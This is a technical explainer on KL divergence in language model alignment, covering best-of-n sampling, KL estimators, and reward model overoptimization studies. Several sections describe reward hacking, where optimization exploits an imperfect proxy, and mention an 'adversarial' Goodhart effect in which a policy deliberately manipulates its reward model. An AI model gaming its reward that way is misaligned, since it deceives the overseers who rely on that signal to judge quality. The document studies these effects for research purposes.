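Best-of-n does much better when the reward depends only on how answers rank. Evaluators often report a win rate, the chance that a policy's answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and exactly that often when scores are continuous. With continuous scores, best-of-4 wins 80.0% of the time, and the best possible policy with the same divergence wins 80.4%. At n = 16, both win 94.1% of the time.

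Another method, which Beirami and colleagues call "rewind-and-repeat", keeps drawing until an answer clears a fixed threshold. If a share w of the reference model's answers clears it, the divergence is exactly log₂(1/w), as for any process that hits a target and changes nothing else. With the threshold set to match best-of-16's divergence, this method wins only 92.0% of the time but needs about 6 draws on average instead of 16, so it is less efficient per bit but more efficient per sample.

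For bounded rewards, best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, and Mroueh bounds the gap at finite n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the same gap per token for very long outputs in which each token can depend on earlier ones.

### The square-root limit on reward

The identity above also limits how much reward a given divergence can produce. Suppose the reward is light-tailed under the reference model, in the specific sense that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then ln Z is at most β times the reference model's average reward, plus β²σ²/2. Since KL(P‖P_β) is never negative, the identity gives

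reward gain ≤ KL/β + βσ²/2

for every positive β. The right side is smallest at β = √(2·KL)/σ, which leaves

reward gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL), with KL in nats, or 1.18·σ·√(KL in bits).

This limit is Mroueh's result, and it explains why reward tended to grow with the square root of KL in earlier experiments. The limit holds for every policy, however the developer produced it, so a better algorithm cannot exceed it. If rewards are normally distributed, tilting reaches the limit exactly and best-of-n comes close. The best of 16, 1,000 and 60,000 draws lie on average 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with limits of 1.9, 3.4 and 4.5. Going from 16 draws to 60,000 raises the bits from 2.6 to 14.4 but multiplies the gain by only about 2.4.

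The bound also gives the minimum divergence needed for a given gain in reward. A reward between 0 and 1 has σ of at most 1/2, so the Qwen copy that learned by imitation, which gained 0.474, must have a divergence of at least 0.65 bits. This is slightly weaker than the earlier minimum of 0.69 bits.

The limit on average reward gains an extra term proportional to KL divergence when the reward's tails are somewhat heavier, and disappears when they are heavy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a policy can then have an arbitrarily large average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by putting a little extra probability on extremely high-scoring answers. Best-of-n is safer here because it can't multiply any answer's probability by more than n. For the family of tails they study, its reward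 gain grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal-like tails and below 1 for heavy ones.

All of this applies to the proxy reward, which is the one the process optimizes. If the proxy increasingly overestimates the gold reward as the policy moves away from the reference, Mroueh's bound on the gold reward gains a negative term, which is consistent with the decline Gao and colleagues measured.

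### Softer selection

Nobody can sample directly from a language model's tilted distribution, because choosing one token would require summing over every possible continuation. Two methods from 2025 approximate the distribution with ordinary samples.

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(β·r). At β = 0 this is the reference model, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. With β fixed and n increasing, it approaches the tilted distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to the soft policy is at most sinh²(β/2)/n nats. At β = 2, 16 samples guarantee a divergence of at most about 0.09 nats (0.12 bits), while at β = 10, guaranteeing 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 samples.

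*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds the soft policy's divergence from the reference model. If no reward exceeds R, the divergence is at most ln[n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−βR))] nats, which is never more than ln n or βR. A developer can therefore cap the divergence by setting β, however many samples they draw.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws one answer plus a random number of extra answers (Poisson-distributed with mean μ) and keeps the best. Averaged over that random number, the chance that all the extra answers fall below percentile u is e^(−μ(1−u)), so the winner's distribution is nearly an exponential tilt. When rewards are uniformly distributed, this distribution's KL divergence from the reference is within 0.007 nats (0.01 bits) of the minimum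 for the same average reward.

Ordinary best-of-n already comes within about 0.02 nats in the same setting, so the main practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is probably that μ can take any positive value, while n must be a whole number.

### What happens to gold reward as n rises

Selecting the best of n samples with an imperfect proxy produces a winner's curse, in which a larger n makes the winner more likely to be an answer the proxy overrates. Khalaf and colleagues built an example from 60,000 responses to one prompt, generated with the small model Pythia-1.4B. They made the proxy agree with the gold reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. As n increased, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, a well-chosen soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from roughly n = 50 onward. At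 n = 50, ordinary best-of-n picks a response from the faulty 5% about 92% of the time.

They then trained small proxy models on preferences from a larger reward model, the gold standard, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold reward again rose and then fell. Soft best-of-n with a tuned β reached the peak without the subsequent fall. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best policy was the reference model.

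Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded gold reward, average gold reward either moves in one direction as n rises or has exactly one turning point. That is too general. In an invented counterexample, gold reward is 1 for answers that the proxy ranks in its top 10%, except those between the top 0.1% and the top 0.001%, and 0 for all others. The average rises from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.95 at n = 50, falls to 0.10 at n = 10,000, and rises again to almost 1 at n = 1,000,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if gold reward rises with the proxy up to some point and falls after it.

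Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point using a sample of answers that have both proxy and gold scores. For soft best-of-n, the turning point is the β at which the proxy percentile and the gold reward are no longer correlated among the selected answers. Given the counterexample, a developer should also check the gold reward on both sides of any turning point HedgeTune finds.

The quality of the proxy determines how much softening helps. Aminian and colleagues generated answers with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and used a language model as the final judge. With a weak reward model, answer quality fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the drop. In their theory, ordinary best-of-n works better when the proxy has no error.

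Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n is suboptimal for average gold reward when the proxy is imperfect. In response, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that win rate is usually the more meaningful target. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate if the proxy ranks typical pairs of answers accurately. Too large an n still leads to reward hacking, so they propose a variant that penalizes answers the reference model was unlikely to give, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as n grows.

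## Estimating the divergence of a trained language model

For best-of-n, we can calculate the divergence from n. Training has no such formula, and we can't sum over every text a model might write because there are infinitely many. But KL(policy‖reference) is the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs, so we can estimate it from a sample of them.

### The procedure

1. Choose the reference model and fix a set of prompts.
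2. Have the trained model write one or more answers to each prompt.
3. Run both models over those answers and record the probability each model gives to every token the trained model wrote.
4. Add up the log-ratios of the tokens in each answer.
5. Average the totals within each prompt, then across prompts.
6. Report the average with an interval.

Lambert fits steps 2 to 4 into six lines of code. Suppose the trained model gave the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and the reference gave them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The log-ratios are 1, 0 and 2 bits, which add up to 3 bits for the answer. The total is negative for an answer that the reference was more likely to produce than the trained model was. The average over a small sample can also be negative, although the true divergence never is.

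The estimate applies only to the prompts used to compute it. Training on mathematics may change a model's responses to equations a great deal and its responses to poetry hardly at all, so an estimate made only with poetry prompts could miss most of the change.

The confidence interval should be calculated from the spread of the per-prompt averages, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. As an invented example, suppose 400 prompts with one answer each give a mean of 10 nats and a standard deviation of 8 nats. The 95% interval is then 10 ± 0.8 nats, or 14.4 ± 1.1 bits. For a fixed total number of answers, using more prompts narrows the interval at least as much as drawing more answers per prompt.

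### Which tokens to count

The total divergence depends heavily on the length of the output. A model that departs from its reference by 0.02 nats per token has a divergence of 10 nats (14.4 bits) over a 500-token answer and 40 nats (57.7 bits) over 2,000 tokens. If training makes answers four times as long, the total can quadruple even though the model departs no further from its reference at any one token. The best-of-n formula and the square-root limit on reward apply to the whole-output figure. The per-token figure is a useful addition when two models write answers of different lengths.

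There are also two ways to calculate a per-token figure. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, and each totals 10 nats. Dividing the total nats by the total tokens gives 0.018 nats per token, but averaging the two answers' rates gives 0.055.

Training code uses both conventions, either summing the KL over a response's tokens or averaging it per token. In Open Instruct, training software from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the logged KL is a sum over the tokens of each response, according to the documentation page *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. GRPO is a popular RL algorithm, and the version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) divides each answer's KL penalty by the answer's length. For a 500-token answer, the two figures differ by a factor of 500.

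If the measurer stops every answer at 1,000 tokens, the estimate covers only those tokens, so on average it can't exceed the full divergence. The sum should include the token that ends an answer, because a change in answer length partly shows up in that token's probability.

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from users, before the answer. The divergence over the full transcript splits into two parts:

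KL(reasoning and answer) = KL(reasoning) + average KL(answer, given the reasoning).

Scoring only the answer tokens, conditioned on the sampled reasoning, measures only the last term. That term can be zero even when the distribution of answers has changed substantially. Suppose RL teaches a model to reason its way to the right answer 90% of the time instead of 25%, and the model always gives the answer its reasoning reached, both before and after training. The two answer distributions diverge by 1.37 bits, but the last term is zero because both versions of the model give the same answer after the same reasoning.

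Calculating the divergence of the answers alone would require summing each answer's probability over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. It is much easier to calculate the probability of a full transcript, reasoning included, and the divergence of the transcripts is at least as large as that of the answers. Outsiders can't do this calculation if the developer hides the reasoning.

In agentic tasks, the transcript also contains text the model didn't write, such as search results. The sum should exclude those tokens. Their true log-ratio is zero, because tools respond to a given request by the same rules whichever model made it.

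### Temperature and direction

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's next-token probabilities before sampling. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to the invented example in which the model answers well 90% of the time and its reference 25% of the time. It treats each answer as a single token.

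| Temperatures (illustration) | Trained model answers well | Reference answers well | KL(policy‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 90% | 25% | 1.37 bits |
| Trained 0.5, reference 1 | 98.8% | 25% | 1.89 bits |
| Both 0.5 | 98.8% | 10% | 3.19 bits |
| Trained 0, reference 1 | 100% | 25% | 2 bits |
| Both 0 | 100% | 0% | Infinite |

The weights are the same in every row, so an estimate means little without its temperatures. To measure what users experience, the natural choice is to sample from the trained model at the temperature they get. The trained model has to be scored at the same temperature it was sampled at. Sampling at 0.5 but scoring the trained model at 1 gives 1.79 bits here, which is not the divergence of any pair in the table.

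Many systems also sample only from a shortlist of likely tokens (top-p or top-k sampling). If the reference uses its own shortlist, any token outside it has zero probability and the estimate can become infinite, so leaving the reference unrestricted is safer. DeepSeek's developers had a related problem in training because the model that wrote the answers used a shortlist and the model being updated did not. They fixed it by applying the same shortlist to both.

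They also found that the fast software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token, the two programs may activate different parts for the same token. Scoring both models with the same software reduces this source of error.

To estimate KL(reference‖policy), the measurer has to sample from the reference instead. Flipping the log-ratios of the trained model's answers just gives −KL(policy‖reference).

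### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

The procedure above averages the plain log-ratio. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared it with two alternatives. Let r be the reference's probability for a sampled output divided by the policy's. Then

k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½·(ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

k1 is the log-ratio itself, so it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is the true divergence. k2 can't be negative, but it is biased. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over the policy's outputs is Σ P(y)·Q(y)/P(y) = 1, provided the policy can produce everything the reference can, so the extra term averages zero and k3 is also unbiased. It can't be negative either, because ln r never exceeds r − 1.

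Here are all three estimators for the invented model at temperature 1, where r is 0.25/0.9 for a good answer and 0.75/0.1 for a bad one. The formulas for k2 and k3 work only in nats, so we convert to bits last.

| Estimator | Good answer (90%) | Bad answer (10%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.85 bits | −2.91 bits | 1.37 bits | 1.43 bits |
| k2 | 1.18 bits | 2.93 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.52 bits |
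| k3 | 0.81 bits | 6.47 bits | 1.37 bits | 1.70 bits |

k2 comes close to the truth here mostly by luck. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005 nats, k2's bias was only 0.2%, and the standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true value for k1 but only 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At 0.5 nats, k2 was 25% too high, and the standard deviations were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value. He concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

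k3 loses its advantage at larger divergences. For the same kind of normal distributions, k1 has a variance of 2·KL and k3 has a variance of e^(2·KL) − 1 − 2·KL, with KL in nats. k3 is therefore noisier than k1 once the divergence passes 0.63 nats (0.91 bits). At 5 nats (7.2 bits), the standard deviation is 3.2 nats for k1 and 148 for k3. So k3 suits single tokens, on which two models usually differ little, and is a poor choice for whole outputs.

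k3 varied far more than k1 in an experiment that Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reported in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 answers to each of 512 prompts. With one answer per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3's large spread came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the tuned model almost never did, so r was enormous when one appeared.

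They attributed k3's low average to numerical instability, but undersampling would have the same effect. The gap between 6.28 and 6.76 implies that r averaged about 0.52 in the samples rather than the expected 1. This would happen if the samples missed most of the answers with the largest ratios. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes similar trouble with k3 on whole outputs, where rare, extreme spikes derailed training.

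Both k1 and k3 also require samples from the right model. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, k3 stays non-negative but estimates neither direction of the KL divergence. A plausible-looking k3 value therefore doesn't show that the samples came from the right model.

### Reducing the noise

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but k1 uses only the probability of the sampled token. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the divergence of whole outputs equals the expected sum of the divergences between the models' next-token distributions. Amini and colleagues therefore replace each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence at that position, calculated over the whole vocabulary. Statisticians call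 this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellization.

The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and computing it takes no extra runs of either model. It does require both models' full next-token probabilities, which commercial interfaces may not provide. On the film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 nats, so about half as many samples would give the same precision.

Amini and colleagues also stated as a theorem that this estimator is never noisier than k1. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* that this is false in general. As a counterexample, suppose the reference model opens an answer with word A three-quarters of the time and with word B otherwise. After A it picks one of three endings with equal probability, and after B there is only one ending. The trained model opens with A or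 B equally often and always picks the same one of the three endings after A.

The trained model gives each of its two answers with probability 1/2, up from 1/4 under the reference model, so k1 is exactly 1 bit for every sample. The token-by-token method gives 1.79 bits when the answer opens with A and 0.21 when it opens with B, which average to the correct 1 bit but vary between samples. k1 doesn't vary here because the trained model gives only target answers and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged, which makes the log-ratio the same for every output.

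Re and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two estimators. With the best weight, the mixture is never noisier than k1 or the token-by-token method, because all the weight can be put on either one. The measurer has to estimate the best weight from data, and they give a way to do so without introducing bias. In their tests on entropy, KL divergence and similar quantities, even the simple token-by-token method reduced the variance for every pair of models, in the best case by as much as taking 17 times more samples would have.

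### Models with different tokenizers

Two models from different families may split the same text into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities can't be compared one by one. An evaluator can still add up each model's log-probabilities over the whole answer and subtract one total from the other. This is slightly inexact because a model can usually produce the same text through several different token sequences. Counting only one of them underestimates the text's probability, and the errors for the two models may not cancel.

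Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, compared 552 models, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, without sampling from any of them. They scored a fixed set of prompts and answers with every model, then approximated the KL divergence between two models as half the variance of their log-likelihood ratio. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that when two models are close, half this variance approximates the divergence in both directions.

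Half the variance of the log-ratio can be a very poor estimate of the divergence when the models are far apart. In the running example, it is 0.71 bits, while the true divergences are 1.37 and 1.72. If a model hits a target and changes nothing else, the log-ratio is the same for all of that model's answers, so half the variance is zero however small the target was. A fixed set of answers may also contain no examples of the habits that training introduced. The method seems well suited to mapping hundreds of models, but sampling is better for comparing a single trained model with its reference.

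### Errors when the estimate becomes a penalty

Developers who penalize KL during RL need its gradient, which the training software uses to update the weights. The weights affect both the log-ratio of each output and how often each output appears, and KL depends on both. Software that differentiates an estimate on a fixed set of samples accounts only for the change in the log-ratios.

Tang and Munos worked out the gradient that each estimator gives when it is used as a penalty. Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(reference‖policy) instead of the intended KL(policy‖reference). k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but it gives the right gradient for a single choice. Applying any of the three token by token also leaves out each token's effect on later ones.

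The classic alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics.

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss and differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero gradient on average, unstable in several runs |
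| k3 | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Wrong gradient, but stable training |

GRPO usually differentiates the k3 estimate of the divergence. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, Qwen did better with k1 in the reward instead, with average relative improvements of 6% on mathematics questions and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions.

These results assume that the current model wrote the answers. In practice, a slightly older version often wrote them, which biases all four setups. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a correction that multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current model's probability to the older one's. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, though that gradient is unbiased only if the current model wrote the answers.

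A published penalty coefficient is therefore weak evidence of how far a model moved. Two developers who both report a coefficient of 0.05 may have applied quite different penalties, and a developer who differentiated k1 applied none on average.

### What sampling misses

The interval reflects only the variation that appears in the sample. Suppose that in 1% of its answers, a trained model writes a long passage that the reference would almost never write, with a log-ratio of 1,000 bits. Those answers add 10 bits to the divergence. A sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate will be about 10 bits too low and the interval won't reflect the error. Reporting the largest log-ratio in the sample helps a little, since one extreme value suggests there may be others.

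If the reference gives an output exactly zero probability, the true divergence is infinite. Software may replace the zero with a tiny positive number to avoid an error, and the estimate then depends on which number the programmer chose.

Other behavior is too rare to affect the average much, even if it appears in the sample. If one answer in 10,000 has a log-ratio of 100 bits, it adds only 0.01 bits to the average, however much harm it could do. A sample of 1,000 answers would contain no such answer about 90% of the time. If none of 1,000 answers shows a behavior, its probability could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

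The token-by-token estimator helps slightly, because it includes the chance of a token that would have led into the rare behavior, but it doesn't include what would have followed. A measurer who knows what to look for can use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes the behavior more common and then reweights the results. This can still take a lot of computation. Re and colleagues reduced the variance of one such estimator of rare-event probabilities by a median of 12%, and matching that improvement with more samples would have taken about 900,000 extra answers.

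### Divergences in real training runs

Amini and colleagues measured a divergence of 6.76 nats, or 9.75 bits, for a model they trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Keeping the best of 2,300 answers gives about the same divergence.

For RL at a larger scale, Lambert shows the public log of a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model from Ai2. The run started from the pretrained model, without SFT, and had no KL penalty. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the logged KL rose and then fluctuated instead of growing without limit. Lambert calls this pattern healthy and says that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

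Ai2 has also released tracked runs for OLMo-2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and the Llama-based Tulu 3.1. Its older GRPO program logs several quantities with "KL" in their names. One is the summed divergence from the reference, and two are variants that use other estimators. Another is an approximate KL for monitoring stability, which by convention compares successive versions of the policy, so it can stay tiny throughout a run that ends far from its starting point.

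In early RL on human preferences, developers often knew roughly what the final divergence would be because they set a target for it. A controller raised the penalty coefficient when KL was above the target and lowered it when KL was below, by at most 2% per step. According to Lambert, this made runs with different random seeds comparable because they ended at the same KL budget.

Recent training recipes rarely allow such comparisons. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of their final recipe. DeepSeek's developers found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

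These developers worry more about drift between the model that writes the answers and the model being updated. DeepSeek's code, for example, excludes low-reward answers from training if this drift is too large. This drift does not measure the total distance from the starting model.

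## How far a model can be optimized before true quality falls

A divergence in bits measures how far a model has moved from its reference, but not whether its answers have become better or worse. To find that out, researchers optimize a model against a proxy reward, measure the gold reward at many distances from the reference, and look for the distance at which the gold reward stops rising. Overoptimization was a familiar problem by 2022, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully. Most later studies reuse their set-up or test their curves.

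### The original experiment

Fitting a curve takes many precise ratings, and human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the gold standard. It was the 6-billion-parameter model used to train InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

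The policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They optimized it against each proxy with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard RL algorithm at the time. They used a KL penalty in only one experiment. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the initial policy averaged 0 and the variance was 1.

Under both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Individual prompts are much messier than the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a ramble about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The highest out of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The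 gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it too is only a stand-in for human judgment.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence in nats. For best-of-n, the average gold reward followed

R = d(α − β·d)

and for RL it followed

R = d(α − β·ln d).

They fitted α and β to the data for each method. Roughly, α is how fast gold reward rises at first, and β is how fast further optimization erodes the gain.

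True quality peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For RL, it is α − β·ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. Squaring the value of d at the peak gives the divergence there in nats. The table gives an example with invented coefficients.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | d = α/2β | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
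| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |
| Coefficients (illustration) | α = 0.6, β = 0.12 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 |
| Peak (illustration) | 9.0 bits (6.25 nats) | 79 bits (54.6 nats) |
| Gain gone (illustration) | 36 bits (25 nats) | 582 bits (403 nats) |

With these numbers, best-of-n should stop at about 1,400 samples. The coefficients are only valid for nats, so it is safest to find the peak in nats and convert to bits afterwards. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β, although one caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score.

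The evidence for the best-of-n curve is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (8.5 bits), and it then predicted their new results up to n = 60,000 (14.4 bits) well. The RL curve had no such test. They fitted it to the early part of each run and extended it to the rest, but they had already seen the rest when they chose its form.

The RL curve also can't be right near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite. At a small enough divergence, it predicts more reward than the square-root limit allows for light-tailed rewards. With the invented coefficients, this happens only below about 0.0004 bits, so it hardly matters in practice. Of the two finite-slope alternatives tried, one extrapolated worse and the other needed an extra coefficient.

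### What moves the peak

Larger proxies can be optimized further before true quality falls. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For RL, α hardly changed, so Gao and colleagues could treat it as constant and describe the effect of proxy size with β alone. A developer who has fitted the coefficients for a few small proxies could therefore predict the peak in true quality for a larger one.

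The RL peak is very sensitive to β because β appears in an exponent. In the illustration, lowering β by a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.15, moves the peak from 79 bits to 582. The same proportional cut in the best-of-n example moves the peak from 9 bits to 16.

More comparison data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not change the gold reward, but using four times as much fresh data raised it substantially. The trends in α and β were less clean for data size than for proxy size.

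Policy size had surprisingly little effect on how far a policy could be optimized before gold reward fell. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is suggestive at best.

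The KL penalty did not measurably change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It made the run settle at a lower divergence, so it affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why gold reward rises and then falls

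Gao and colleagues explain the coefficients with a taxonomy of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the "regressional" kind, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold gain is the proxy gain times

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

For example, if the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, the gold reward rises by three-quarters of any gain in the proxy. It never falls as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

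"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in true quality mostly to a different effect, "extremal" Goodhart. Optimization pushes the policy toward answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores are less reliable for such answers. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. The paper links β mainly to this effect, so the drop in β for larger proxies would mean that those proxies are more robust.

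A "causal" effect, where the proxy rewards something that merely accompanies quality, would produce curves much like those of the regressional kind. In the "adversarial" kind, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) describes its models as too weak for that and cautions that the curves may break down once models are capable of it. Its results should therefore be extrapolated to much stronger models only with caution.

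### The same bits under different methods

RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In RL, each step modifies the policy from the previous step, and without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The same number of bits therefore affects the two methods differently. With the invented coefficients above, 20 bits takes best-of-n well past its peak, where it keeps 76% of its best gain, while RL is still improving and has reached 85% of its best gain.

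Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of optimization within one method, where it gives clean trends and consistent peaks. They advise against using it to compare methods, partly because some changes add KL without affecting either score, while others alter behavior but add very little KL.

Their alternative is to compare RL and best-of-n at equal proxy reward, since both optimize it. On this scale the two methods' gold curves look much more alike, though RL starts with a wider gap between proxy and gold and then reaches a higher peak. The comparison works only if both methods optimize the same proxy, because two reward models have no common scale.

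### Does the curve appear without a reward model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related algorithms overoptimize even though they use no separate reward model and so have no proxy score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) at seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones.

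Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. IPO at that size was an exception and showed little or no overoptimization.

The 2022 RL curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, did about as well. Since a quadratic in d is essentially the best-of-n curve, the experiment confirms the hump and the usefulness of the square root without settling which formula is right.

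Model size mattered much more here. The smallest model reached much higher divergences and began to deteriorate almost immediately. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding about policy size, because the policy in these algorithms is also its own reward model, so making the policy smaller makes the reward model smaller too.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at predicting preferences had much relation to the win rate. Developers therefore get little warning of the decline from the numbers they already have during training.

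### Starting again with fresh feedback

A common remedy is to optimize for a while, collect new preferences on the latest answers, train a new reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues predicted the effect from their RL curve. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Then

R = k · (d/k) · [α − β·ln(d/k)] = d(α − β·ln d + β·ln k).

Iterating for k rounds adds βd·ln k to the gold reward. This formula is optimistic. Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at k times the original distance, or k² times the divergence, and makes it k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best achievable gain.

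Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds and found much smaller benefits. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxies 70 or 160 million and their gold model 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score turned negative at divergences above about 200 nats (289 bits). In the final round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, at least when each round restarted from the SFT model. For most recipes, the gains flattened after three rounds.

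The most reliable method pooled the preference data from all rounds and restarted the policy from the SFT model each time. Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula describes, worked worst. Those policies overoptimized in the early rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. The formula assumes short rounds, so these results aren't a clean test of it, but they suggest that a developer who iterates without restarting should stop each round well before the gold score peaks, because an overoptimized policy is hard to recover.

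### A plateau instead of a fall

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did not see the collapse when they ran RL with a KL penalty on policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold standard. The gold reward rose and then stayed almost flat while the proxy reward kept climbing. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain, but the gold reward had fallen from its peak by at most 0.10 standard deviations.

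They credit the KL penalty with preventing the fall. This fits the 2022 finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, but they have little direct evidence. One run with a weaker penalty fell by 0.067 standard deviations and runs with stronger penalties fell by at most 0.007, but some of these settings had only one run, and the main runs already varied by more than that.

The amount of comparison data had a clearer effect. When Wang and colleagues kept the best of 64 answers, 42% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gold gain for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, compared with 25% for 20,000 comparisons and 17% for 80,000.

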